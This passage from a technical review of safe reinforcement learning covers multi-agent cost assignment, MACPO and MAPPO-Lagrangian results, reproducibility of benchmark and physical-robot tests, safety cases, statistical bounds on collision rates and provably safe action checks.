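CRAX is a new program, so its results could differ from Safety-Gymnasium's because of mistakes or changes in the physics. Tomilin and colleagues compared the two on the velocity task with the four-legged Ant, using PPO-Lagrangian, ten seeds and 2 million steps. In both programs, the agents reached a return of nearly 3,000 with a cost that fluctuated around 25, but this took about 1 million steps in CRAX and about 1.9 million in Safety-Gymnasium. The agents in CRAX also exceeded the cost limit by less on the way. The two programs calculate contact between objects differently and use different versions of PPO, so the cause of these differences is unclear.

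This is reassuring, but it covers only one robot, one task and one algorithm. A similar check is not possible on Goal or Push, which Tomilin and colleagues deliberately changed, or on the four new tasks, which have no original to compare with.

MJX also lacks some of the collision types in ordinary MuJoCo, which limits what CRAX can simulate. When the robots had to rely on camera images, no algorithm, including plain PPO, learned anything useful on five of the eight tasks. The evaluation leaves out model-based algorithms, which learn to predict the effects of their actions, and every task has only one robot.

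## Multi-agent benchmarks and whose safety is counted

The designer of a task with several robots must decide which of them a collision counts against. That choice can change whether a policy is judged safe, even though the robots behave the same way.

### Who pays for a collision

Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, state the problem as a constrained Markov game. All the agents share one reward, but each has its own costs and limits:

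maximise over π: E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]  subject to  E[ Σₜ γᵗ Cⱼⁱ(sₜ, aₜⁱ) ] ≤ cⱼⁱ  for every agent i and cost j

Here sₜ is the state at step t, aₜ is the list of all the agents' actions, aₜⁱ is agent i's own action, and γ is the discount factor. The joint policy π combines the agents' separate policies, and it is safe only if every agent meets all its limits. Only an agent's own action directly affects its cost, but the other agents' actions help determine the state. For example, a car that runs a red light may hit nobody but still cause a dangerous jam for the cars behind it.

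The designer chooses the cost functions in the formula. Suppose two warehouse robots, A and B, spend an average of 10 and 15 steps per episode in hazards, respectively. They spend another 12 steps in contact with each other, because A keeps driving into B. Each robot has a cost limit of 25.

| Who pays for the contact | A's cost | B's cost | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both robots | 22 | 27 | B fails |
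| Only A | 22 | 15 | Both pass |
| The team, once | 37 together | | Fails a team limit of 25, passes one of 50 |

Assigning the cost only to A, which seems fairest, requires a programmed rule for deciding which robot is at fault. If the rule always blames the robot that was moving, a robot that stops abruptly in front of another never receives a cost. If both robots receive the cost, adding their totals gives 49, because every contact step counts twice. Averaging the totals gives 24.5, which hides B's failure.

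Researchers have used several of these rules. In *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a contact between two robots adds to the cost of both. An agent's cost at each step is the number of other agents within a set distance, so when three robots bunch together, each has a cost of 2. Their total is 6 per step, compared with 2 for a contact between two robots. *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System* (2025) also treats collisions as cost and gives every agent the same cost limit. With a limit of 1, the agents took longer routes and were less likely to collide than with a limit of 6.

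In *Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design* (2026), if any one of the four ground robots hits something during training, the episode ends for all of them. This gives the team a strong incentive to avoid collisions, but robots that did not cause the collision also lose their reward, which probably makes it harder to learn which action caused it.

### Why robots that learn together are less stable

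Each robot's environment includes the other robots, so it changes whenever they learn. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* lists this non-stationarity among the open problems of multi-agent safety.

Suppose two vehicles, A and B, often meet at a blind junction, and each drives on without waiting 10% of the time. They collide only if both drive on, which happens in 1% of meetings, and the limit on collisions is 5%. A calculates that it could drive on 30% of the time, because if B stays at 10%, the collision rate would rise only to 3%. B makes the same calculation. When both change, the rate is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, which is above the limit.

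Each robot now measures a rate above the 5% limit. If only one robot changed its behavior, it would have to drive on just 17% of the time to bring the rate down to 5%. Both make this change, so the rate falls to 2.8%, below the limit, although neither made an arithmetic mistake.

Measurement error also matters more as the number of robots grows. If each of eight robots has a 90% chance of scoring within its limit, and the errors are independent, the chance that all eight do so is 43%.

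### How MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian work

Gu and colleagues introduced the two algorithms that later work most often treats as the reference. MACPO, one of the two, extends CPO to several agents. After each batch of experience, the agents update one at a time in a new random order. Each agent makes a CPO update that uses the team's reward but only its own costs and limits. Its reward estimate accounts for the new policies of the agents that have already updated.

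The safety guarantee rests on a bound. After an update, agent i's expected cost satisfies

Jⁱ(new) ≤ Jⁱ(old) + Lⁱ + ν Σₕ Dₕ

where Lⁱ is the estimated effect of agent i's own change and Dₕ measures how much agent h's policy has changed, in the state where it changed most. The last term allows for the harm that the agents' changes could do to agent i beyond that estimate. In the theoretical version of the algorithm, each agent keeps its step small enough to leave room under everybody else's limits. Gu and colleagues prove that the team's reward then never falls and that every agent stays within its limits after every update.

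The proof assumes that the starting policies are already safe, that the program has the exact advantage of every action in every state, and that it can find the state where a policy has changed most. With neural networks and continuous sensor readings, a program can do none of this exactly. The permitted steps would also be tiny, because ν is 4γ/(1 − γ)² times the largest cost advantage. With γ = 0.99 and a largest advantage of 1, ν is 39,600. If B is one unit of cost below its limit, A may change its policy by at most 1/39,600, or about 0.000025.

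The practical program allows an average change of 0.0065 on the walking robots, about 260 times as much. It also drops the last term of the bound. Each agent checks only its own cost, which it estimates as if the other agents had not changed, so MACPO can repeat the mistake that A and B made at the junction. *SafeDiSTL* (2026), which proposes a way to divide a joint constraint among agents, also notes that MACPO's practical updates cannot guarantee safety on every trajectory.

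MAPPO-Lagrangian keeps MACPO's random update order and its way of estimating reward, but replaces the constrained step with a penalty. Each agent has a separate multiplier for each of its limits and uses PPO's clip to keep its updates small. According to the 2022 review by Gu and colleagues, the algorithm takes less computation than MACPO on most of the difficult tasks but does not guarantee that hard constraints are satisfied.

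The review also credits MAPPO-Lagrangian with avoiding the usual sensitivity to the multiplier's starting value, but this does not settle how fast the multiplier should change. The original paper lists a multiplier coefficient of 0.78 and a learning rate of 0.001. Ji and colleagues list a starting value of 0.00001 and a learning rate of 0.78. Since 0.78 is an unusual value and appears in a different role in each paper, somebody may have swapped two settings, though neither paper mentions it. *Safe and Scalable Multi-Drone Payload Transport via CBF-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports trying learning rates of 0.0000001 and 0.0001. Different units of cost may explain part of this range, but the name "MAPPO-Lagrangian" alone does not specify a baseline.

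### A missing row in Safety-Gymnasium's results

Ji and colleagues tested both algorithms on velocity tasks in which several controllers share one robot. In "HalfCheetah 2x3", for example, two controllers each move three joints. The first number in the table is reward divided by the reward of MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO that does not account for cost. The second is cost divided by the limit of 25.

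| Task | MAPPO-Lagrangian | MACPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ant 2x4 | 0.57, 0.00 | 0.51, 0.14 |
| Ant 4x2 | 0.50, 0.00 | 0.50, 0.01 |
| HalfCheetah 2x3 | 0.35, 0.01 | 0.49, 1.28 |
| HalfCheetah 6x1 | 0.28, 0.02 | 0.36, 0.37 |
| Hopper 3x1 | 0.47, 0.00 | 0.22, 1.03 |
| Humanoid 9\|8 | 0.54, 0.84 | 0.53, 1.30 |
| Walker2d 2x3 | 0.60, 0.01 | 0.27, 1.21 |
| Swimmer 2x1 | 0.70, 2.39 | −0.10, 0.83 |

The paper's text refers to eight tasks, but its main table lists only the first seven. MAPPO-Lagrangian stays within the cost limit on all seven, while MACPO exceeds it on four. Scores for the eighth task, Swimmer, appear only in an appendix, as raw numbers. MAPPO-Lagrangian has a cost of 59.7 on Swimmer, the largest violation by either algorithm on any task. The omission may well be an oversight, but anyone who reads only the main table will conclude that MAPPO-Lagrangian never exceeded the limit.

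These results also reverse the impression from the original experiments, where both algorithms brought costs close to zero and MACPO did so more steadily. Gu and colleagues used walls and moving obstacles instead of a speed limit, with cost limits as low as 0.2 for Ant. The tasks, limits and settings all changed, so it is impossible to say which of these changes hurt MACPO.

Dividing by MAPPO's reward also hides how low that reward can be. MAPPO earned 974 on Humanoid, whereas ordinary PPO, with one controller for the whole body, earned 9,118. If the two versions of the task are otherwise the same, the 0.54 in the table is about half of a very poor score. MAPPO came much closer to PPO on Ant (about 4,300 against 5,900), so splitting the Humanoid's body seems to have made learning especially hard.

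### Several controllers in one body

The controllers in these tasks share a body, so there is no need to decide which of them should be assigned the cost of a collision. In the original Ant task, every controller incurs a cost of 1 when the robot topples over or its torso comes within 1.8 metres of a wall. The controllers are therefore always safe or unsafe together, and assigning the cost to one controller, to each of them or to the team as a whole changes the total only by a constant factor. The controllers also cannot collide with each other or move out of each other's sight.

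Even the task in which two robotic arms fit a peg into a hole has a single cost, which depends on the peg's position relative to the hole.

Gu and colleagues designed these tasks with modular robots in mind, which engineers assemble from parts for different jobs. The tasks are reasonable tests for that purpose. They show whether several learners can coordinate a difficult movement under a common limit, which is also part of what separate robots need. They are much weaker evidence that two forklifts will avoid each other, because each must predict the behavior of a machine that may have a different goal.

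Some evaluations include both tasks with separate agents and tasks that split control of one robot's body among several agents. *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration* (2024) penalizes rovers for collisions and also uses split versions of Ant and HalfCheetah. *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (2025) combines split HalfCheetah tasks with tasks in which separate agents must spread out over a set of goals. In most of its tasks with separate agents, the whole team loses reward according to how far each goal is from the nearest agent. Good results on both kinds of task are better evidence that an algorithm will work with separate robots than good results on split-body tasks alone.

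### Reproducibility in cooperative learning without costs

Multi-agent learning had trouble with reproducibility before researchers added safety limits. Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, examined 75 papers published between 2016 and 2022. A third gave no proper measure of uncertainty, and many did not report how often they tested their agents or on how many episodes.

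They looked most closely at QMIX, the most popular algorithm in their sample, and at the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of video-game battles in which each agent controls one unit. Reported scores for QMIX on the same battle map differed widely between papers. Differences in the SMAC version and the length of training explained some of the gap. Scores still differed after they matched those and every other detail the papers mentioned, so the remaining gap must come from unreported details or chance.

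The choice of maps also mattered. Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed the original SMAC experiments, in which QMIX beat the rival algorithm VDN over 14 maps. When they kept only six of those maps, two from each level of difficulty, the difference in performance disappeared and VDN appeared to learn from less experience than QMIX. Six maps is typical for a paper in this field, so a researcher could have reached either conclusion while following convention.

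Their proposed protocol sets defaults for a comparison:

- ten training runs per algorithm and task
- 20 million training steps for on-policy algorithms and 2 million for off-policy ones
- a test of 32 episodes after every 10,000 steps
- a final test of 320 episodes with the best joint policy found during training
- interquartile means with 95% bootstrap intervals for results across tasks

They also recommend that benchmark designers specify the minimum set of tasks, that every baseline get the same computing budget for tuning, and that researchers publish their raw results.

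*BenchMARL* (Bettini, Prorok and Moens, 2023) implements much of this in software. The library keeps every setting in configuration files separate from the code, so a researcher can share an experiment by sharing its files. It can also save results in the format that the protocol's analysis tools require. But the first published comparison, of nine algorithms on three multi-robot tasks, used only three seeds. Agarwal and colleagues had found that bootstrap intervals are too narrow with so few runs, so the comparison was not reliable despite the good reporting tools. None of the nine algorithms has a cost limit.

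By 2021, the best algorithms were winning nearly 100% of battles on most of the popular SMAC maps. This made the algorithms hard to tell apart and raised the suspicion that researchers had fitted them to those maps. The later SMACv2 benchmark addresses this weakness by generating new scenarios. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still called multi-agent evaluation "fragile" in 2026, because a method can look strong due to a single map, number of agents or implementation detail.

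### Adapting the protocol to costs

Gorsane and colleagues argue that standard statistical tools suit cooperative learning because there is only one return to track. If each of eight robots in a team also has its own cost, there are nine quantities to track, the shared return and eight costs. The paper's rules on fixed tasks, equal tuning and raw data work just as well with costs, and ten training runs remain a sensible minimum. Three other parts of its protocol need changing.

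The most important change the protocol needs is a new definition of the best policy. Suppose the cost limit is 25, and a team has a return of 90 and a cost of 60 at one point in training, and a return of 70 and a cost of 20 later. The protocol would keep the earlier policy because its return is higher, even though it exceeds the cost limit. When there are costs, the best policy should be the one with the highest return among those that keep every robot within its limits.

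This change makes the final test more useful. A run of 20 million steps produces 2,000 intermediate tests, and some policies will pass a 32-episode test by luck. Testing the chosen policy on 320 new episodes removes most of the effect of that luck.

The protocol also rescales returns so that the worst algorithm on a task scores 0 and the best scores 1. If two safe algorithms earn 40 and 60, they score 0 and 1. Adding an unsafe algorithm that earns 200 cuts the second score from 1 to 0.125, which makes the safe algorithms look almost equal. Researchers could avoid this by using the best safe algorithm's return as the top of the scale.

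Finally, costs need a measure that includes the worst runs, which the interquartile mean leaves out. For a team, the measure should also include the cost of the worst robot, because an average over robots can hide one that collides with the others.

### Recent tests with separate robots

Recent studies of separate robots do not yet use a common measure of safety. The payload study reports a "safety rate", the share of drones that satisfy every constraint for a whole episode, over 25 scenarios for each team size from three to eight drones. If two of eight drones collided in every scenario and the other six satisfied every constraint, the safety rate would be 75%, although no flight was safe. For drones that carry one load together, the share of safe flights seems more useful.

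*Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026) adds the task cost to the safety penalty in its training score, so a team with a task cost of 30 and no penalty scores the same as one with a task cost of 10 and a penalty of 20. The paper separately reports a violation rate from test episodes, which distinguishes the two. *Safe Multi-Agent Navigation guided by Goal-Conditioned Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets a cost limit of 10, but its cost rises gradually as an agent approaches an obstacle, so a total of 10 does not mean ten collisions.

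The baselines differ too. In *Dual-Quadruped Collaborative Transportation in Narrow Environments via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two four-legged robots carry a load together, and a new mechanism allocates the constraints between them. The method had much lower costs than MAPPO and HAPPO, but neither has a cost limit, so almost any constrained algorithm should beat them on cost. The method also earned a higher reward than other constrained methods, which is better evidence for the mechanism.

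*MuJoCo-Drones-Gym* (2026) includes a harder coordination test in which twelve drones start on a circle and must each cross to the opposite side. Users can discourage collisions through the reward or add a safety filter, a program that corrects the policy's commands before they reach the motors. Results from the two approaches would measure different things, because a filter can prevent collisions that an unsafe policy would otherwise cause.

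*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) aims for policies that no longer need a safety filter, and tests them on real drones. The drones do not communicate, and a motion-capture system replaces on-board sensors. The obstacles are stacks of buckets with a radius of 0.16 metres, but the policy uses a radius of 0.30 metres to allow for the drone's size and for errors. In four of 18 flights, a drone entered this enlarged zone, but no propeller came within 3 centimetres of a bucket. The share of flights counted as unsafe would therefore be 22% if a benchmark counted entries into the zone, but zero if it counted contact with obstacles.

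Five drones also flew with a policy trained on three, without further training. This test was harder because it had more drones, but easier because it had two obstacles instead of the four used in training.

In a layout with a tight row of obstacles, two drones avoided the buckets but touched each other in the central opening. The motors had followed their commands accurately enough, but the policy had steered both drones towards the same spot.

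## From a benchmark score to a safety argument for a physical robot

Several teams can reproduce the same score in a simulator and still draw the wrong conclusions about the physical robot. To judge whether the robot is safe, an engineer also needs evidence about the machine, the place where it will work and the harm it could do there.

### Control theory and learning on the same tasks

Control engineers usually start from equations that describe how a machine moves, but most of the algorithms discussed so far do not. *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark that can test both approaches. It simulates a cart that must balance a hinged pole, a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) that can only move up and down, and a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. Each machine must either hold a position or follow a path.

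The benchmark gives algorithms the equations of motion if they can use them. It also states each constraint as a formula that must hold at every step i:

c(xᵢ, uᵢ) ≤ 0

Here x is the state of the machine and u is the command it receives. For example, to keep a drone below 2 metres, c would be its height minus 2. Unlike a cost limit of 25, this constraint allows no unsafe steps.

Users can also change the machine's mass, add noise to its commands or sensor readings, or push it with simulated wind. A configuration file records these choices so that another laboratory can repeat them. Gu and colleagues suggest that these options may make the benchmark more suitable than Safety Gym for studying the move from simulation to real robots.

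Yuan and colleagues compared two learning algorithms, PPO and SAC, with the control method GP-MPC. At each step, GP-MPC uses a model to plan a short sequence of commands and carries out only the first. It estimates the model's error from data and stays further from the constraints where that estimate is uncertain. Although its initial model's parameters were 150% too high, GP-MPC performed as well before any training as PPO and SAC did after about 1,000 seconds of simulated experience. It reached its best performance with at most about a tenth of the data they used.

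Yuan and colleagues attribute most of this advantage to the initial model, so the result does not show that GP-MPC learns better from the same knowledge. They also did not try to find the best settings for each method. Comparisons can also unfairly favor learned controllers. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2025) corrected unequal conditions in earlier comparisons of drone controllers and found that learned controllers beat a classical one only during certain rapid changes and were less accurate once the drone had settled.

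Robustness also depended on the type of disturbance. RAP, an algorithm that trains against an adversary that disturbs its commands, coped well with noisy commands but less well when the length of the pole changed. An engineer therefore can't assume a policy that passes one disturbance test will pass another.

### A competition on real drones

These experiments used only simulation, but a competition at IROS 2022, a robotics conference, also used the benchmark as its basis. *A Remote Sim2real Aerial Competition* (Teetaert, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes how teams developed controllers in simulation, which the organisers then ran on a small Crazyflie drone in Toronto. The drone had to fly through a series of gates without hitting anything and stop at a target. It received the exact position of each gate only when it came within half a metre.

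The organisers first checked the simulator by flying seven test controllers 30 times each. The real and simulated paths differed by less than 5 cm on average. The table shows the top three teams' points for safety and speed at each level, with uncertainty increasing at higher levels.

| Team | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Real drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H² | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
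| Ekumen | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| University of Science and Technology of China | 20 | 20 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

H² won on the real drone but had not won any simulated level. Ekumen won the two hardest simulated levels but came last of the three on the real drone. Teetaert and colleagues attribute Ekumen's drop to timing, because its controller needed a lot of computation at each step. The simulator did not enforce a time limit, but a real drone keeps moving while its controller calculates. This problem had not appeared in the 210 test flights, presumably because the organisers' own controllers were fast enough.

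The real flights broadly matched the simulated ones on safety, and the ranking changed mainly because of speed. But the safety score for each level came from only the last episode. When Ekumen ran 100 simulations of level 3, its controller collided in 2% of them and violated a constraint in 4%. A controller with a 2% collision rate has a 98% chance of completing one scored episode without a collision.

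The competition is also weak evidence about reinforcement learning. The top teams relied mainly on path planning and conventional control, and some participants said the scenarios and scoring gave them little reason to use learning.

### Why physical tests are hard to repeat

A simulator can restore exactly the same starting state before every test. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) points out that this is impossible with a physical robot. Two policies tested on a physical robot therefore never face identical conditions.

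Two robots of the same model can also respond differently to the same command. In *SPACE*, Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2026) recorded the commands for one movement on a Franka robot arm and replayed them 50 times. The average position error was 6.3 mm on the original arm and 32.6 mm on a second one. One arm was built in 2022 and the other in 2024, and both ran the same control software. A policy that moved a box onto a desk in 98% of trials on the original arm succeeded in 18% on the second.

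That policy had learned by imitating human demonstrations, but reinforcement learning has the same problem. *Physical Atari* (2026) describes a robot that learns to play video games by watching a screen and moving a joystick. On all six games tested, policies scored worse on a second robot built to the same design. In Pong, the policy moved the paddle in the right direction but kept narrowly missing the ball.

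Both problems were partly reversible. Lee and colleagues changed the policy to predict the arm's movement instead of the command, and added a program that learns which command produces that movement on a particular arm. Calibrating the program took about a minute, and success on the second arm rose to 84%. The game-playing policies improved when they continued learning on the second robot.

Delays cause errors even on a single robot. In *KlaskTron* (2026), a robot plays a table-top game by moving a peg with a magnet under the board. The peg lags about 0.4 cm behind the magnet when it changes direction, which the policy has to learn to allow for. The delay that matters for safety is often in the computer. If a robot moving at 1 metre per second takes an extra tenth of a second to react to a person, it travels 10 cm further before braking. Published comparisons of drone controllers rarely report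 how such delays affect the results, according to *How Tuning, Reference Preview, Actuator Modeling, and Fallback Policies Change Quadrotor Controller* (2026).

A robot also changes during testing. As its battery drains, the same motor command may produce less thrust, so a policy tested last can be at a disadvantage. *The Open Ant* (2026), which describes a four-legged research robot, notes that motors and gearboxes have to withstand the wear from random exploration.

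The surroundings and the people running the test add further differences. In *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026), a test of policies on low-cost robot arms, the lighting varied and some objects wore out. Operators reset the scene incorrectly before two trials and had some discretion over when to stop a trial. At one station, the front camera was misaligned for every policy except one, which may have made that policy look better than the others. Each task ran at only one station, so the experiment could not show whether another station would have given the same results.

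### Recent attempts to repeat results

Several recent studies have measured how stable results on physical robots are. *RoboDojo* (2026) repeated its evaluation of three policies three times, with 18 tasks on three types of robot. The standard deviation of the overall success rate was at most 1.3 percentage points. *AutoEval* (2025), which tests policies at automated robot stations, obtained similar results two months apart. Its stations limit the force in the robot's joints and pause for 20 minutes every six hours so that the motors can cool.

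Automation also replaces the person who resets the scene. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes an automated station that ran about 850 trials of a drawer task a day, with three human interventions in 24 hours. Its results correlated closely with those of human-run tests (r = 0.942). Another project in the survey compared seven policies at seven institutions in more than 600 trials, so the ranking is less likely to depend on a single room or robot.

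These projects mostly retest policies that have already been trained. In *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026), for instance, the developers sent trained policies and instructions to outside groups at a robot company, a university and a research institute, whose results broadly matched the developers' own. Repeating the training is a stricter check. Two students each trained a policy for the *KlaskTron* robot on different days, and both policies reached a similar standard of play, but two training runs are too few to show how often training fails.

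All of this is encouraging for comparing how well robots do a task, but it is less useful for safety, because an overall success rate can vary by less than about a percentage point while the rate of rare accidents doubles.

### Claim, argument and evidence

Engineers use a safety case to connect test results to a decision about a real system. It contains a claim about how safe the system is and under what conditions, along with evidence such as test results, design documents and accident records. It also contains an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claim. A benchmark score only measures performance in a simulator, so the argument must explain why the score is evidence about the physical robot.

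Existing standards give limited help with learned controllers. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) write in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* that functional safety standards have traditionally failed to address the characteristics of machine learning. Researchers have proposed changes to one of these standards, ISO 26262 for road vehicles. Imrie and colleagues instead adapt AMLAS, a guide to building safety cases for machine learning, to cover reinforcement learning.

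Their example is close to Safety Gym's Goal task. A wheeled vehicle has to deliver goods to a destination without hitting an obstacle or spending too long in unsafe zones. Before anyone trains a policy, the engineers study what could go wrong and write requirements. One requirement is that the vehicle must have at least a 0.6 probability of reaching its destination before its energy runs out. Another is that it must not spend more than 20 time steps in an unsafe zone, because they found that about 20 steps in total could seriously endanger the goods.

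Unlike the usual benchmark limit of 25, this limit has a stated reason and applies to each mission instead of the average. The collision requirement is less clear, because it forbids hitting the obstacle on any mission but attaches a probability of 0.1 to this rule. That could mean collisions are allowed in up to a tenth of missions. A safety case needs unambiguous wording so that testers know what to check.

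The guidance then calls for evidence about both the simulator and the policy. The simulator has to reproduce the real dynamics, cover the conditions in which the vehicle will work, and supply the same kind of sensor data. The developers and a separate verification team each write a plan for their own tests. The final stage adds tests of the policy inside the complete system and a log of its errors. If a policy fails verification, the engineers may have to return to an earlier stage.

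A published benchmark result is most like a developer's own tests, since the people who designed the algorithm usually ran the benchmark. Replication by another laboratory adds some independence, but it does not replace a verification team's tests of a particular policy against the requirements for a particular vehicle.

### "This robot seldom hits people"

Suppose a company wants to claim that its delivery robot hits a person in at most one delivery out of 10,000, and its evidence is a low cost on a navigation benchmark.

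A benchmark's cost may not reflect how dangerous a robot's behaviour is. A navigation benchmark might assign a cost of 1 to each step in contact with a moving object, whether the robot touches it at 0.1 metres per second or strikes it at 2 metres per second. At the higher speed, the robot has 400 times the kinetic energy. Simulated objects also do not behave like people, who may run towards the robot or step out from behind a door. Averaging the cost over episodes weakens the evidence further, as discussed earlier. Another laboratory can reproduce the score exactly without finding these faults, because it would use the same benchmark.

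The simulator may not match the robot, and here too, reproducing a result can repeat an error. If the simulated floor has too much grip, every team that uses it will underestimate the stopping distance. Replicating the result in a different simulator is better because that simulator may have different faults. The strongest evidence comes from comparing the simulator with the real machine, as the organisers of the drone competition did. Their experience shows that this comparison has to include the controller the robot will use.

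The policy the company tested may also differ from the one it installs. Someone may have retrained it, switched off its exploration noise or moved it to a slower computer. If the robot keeps learning in service, as the game-playing robots did after changing bodies, its policy soon differs from the one that passed the tests. The company can partly address this by recording the exact version of the policy and its software, which also makes the results easier to reproduce.

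Even with the same policy, the robots themselves may differ. Suppose that 95% of them hit a person in one delivery out of 10,000, but the other 5% have a calibration fault that raises the rate to one in 100. The rate for the whole fleet is then

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0006

or about six in 10,000, which is six times the claimed maximum. A company that tested only one robot would probably have picked a good one. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) uses a better method for measuring task success. It tests policies on two robots that supplied none of the training data, with 60 trials on each.

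Finally, another team might not get the same result. Reproducibility supports this part of the argument most directly. If independent teams obtain the same low cost, the company has less reason to worry that its result came from a lucky seed, an undisclosed setting or a bug in its code. If they do not, it should not use the score as evidence until someone has explained the difference. Even if the teams agree, the company still needs separate evidence on the hazard, the simulator and the robots.

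### How many clean episodes the claim needs

Suppose the robot completes n test episodes without hitting anybody, and the true probability of a collision in each episode is p. If the episodes are independent, the chance of this clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The table shows this bound for several numbers of episodes and how long those episodes would take at the 850 trials a day the automated station achieved.

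| Clean episodes | Upper bound on the collision rate | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 1.7 hours |
| 128 | 2.3% | 3.6 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 28 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | 35 days |

CRAX's 128 test episodes can therefore show only that the rate is probably below 2.3%, which is 230 times the company's claimed maximum. The true rate may be far lower, but 128 episodes are too few to show it. Supporting the claim takes about 30,000 episodes in which the robot hits no one. If it hits someone once, reaching the same bound takes about 47,000 episodes in total.

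Reports of safe behaviour on real robots usually rest on far fewer trials. In *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026), a real drone reached all 12 of its goals. It flew 11 of the 12 legs without a collision and intruded by up to 8 cm on the other. With one failure in 12, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 34%. The flights are useful evidence that the policy works outside the simulator, but there were too few to show that failures are rare.

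A fast simulator can easily run enough episodes. At 1 million steps per second, which CRAX achieved on some tasks, 30,000 episodes of 1,000 steps take half a minute. But the bound applies to collisions in the simulator. It is evidence about the robot only if the company can show that the simulator and the robot are similar enough.

Physical episodes may not be independent either. If the company runs all 30,000 in ten buildings and the robot is safe in all of them, up to 26% of other buildings could still have a layout that makes it dangerous. Testing only a few robots creates the same problem, so the company would do better to spread its tests over many buildings and machines. If it changes the policy afterwards, the earlier episodes no longer directly support the safety claim about the new policy.

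### Checking every action before the robot takes it

An alternative is to prevent unsafe actions instead of counting them. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) reviews methods that check each action before the robot carries it out. The check calculates every state the robot could reach after the action, allowing for disturbances. It approves the action only if all those states are safe and the robot would still have a safe action in each. The second condition prevents the robot from reaching a point where a crash is unavoidable.

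Suppose the policy outputs a speed of 2 metres per second, but the check allows only speeds up to 1.2. Action projection uses the closest allowed action, 1.2 metres per second. Action replacement substitutes another allowed action, such as braking. Action masking limits the policy to allowed speeds before it chooses.

Krasowski and colleagues tested the three methods on a pendulum and a simulated drone, using five learning algorithms with ten seeds each. None of the checked policies violated a constraint, even during training, whereas the unchecked ones kept doing so after they stopped improving. The replacement method earned the highest reward on average. The simulated disturbances always stayed within the range that the check assumed, so the results show that the methods work when the model is right, but not what happens when it is wrong.

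A proof that a robot is safe on a dry floor may not hold on a wet one. On a dry floor, a robot that moves at 2 metres per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared stops within 1 metre. A safety check based on this model would let it keep that speed until it is 1 metre from a person. If the floor is wet and the robot can brake at only 1 metre per second squared, it needs 2 metres to stop, and it hits the person at about 1.4 metres per second.

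The model therefore has to cover the worst conditions the robot will meet. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) describes a check for a Crazyflie drone that used one model, fitted to simulated data, during training and another, fitted to real flights, for the physical tests. A cautious model makes the robot slow down or stop more often. Krasowski and colleagues warn that a vehicle with too strict a check might stay at the side of the road forever.

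The check also requires the positions of the robot and the people, within a known margin of error. If the camera misses a person, the check may approve an action that hits them. Some methods prove only that the robot will not be at fault, leaving out unavoidable collisions that others cause, which is a different claim from "this robot seldom hits people". The reachable states are also hard to calculate for complicated machines, and one well-known technique is impractical with more than four state variables. Even the drone in the experiments, which could move only in a vertical plane, had six. Krasowski and colleagues found few applications to real robots.

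These methods make some of the evidence easier to collect, because the company can measure stopping distances on wet floors without putting anybody in front of the robot. By the same 3/n calculation, if none of 300 independent stops is longer than the model's worst case, the chance that the next one exceeds it is probably below 1%. A 1% bound is much weaker than one in 10,000, but a long stop causes a collision only if a person is also in the way.
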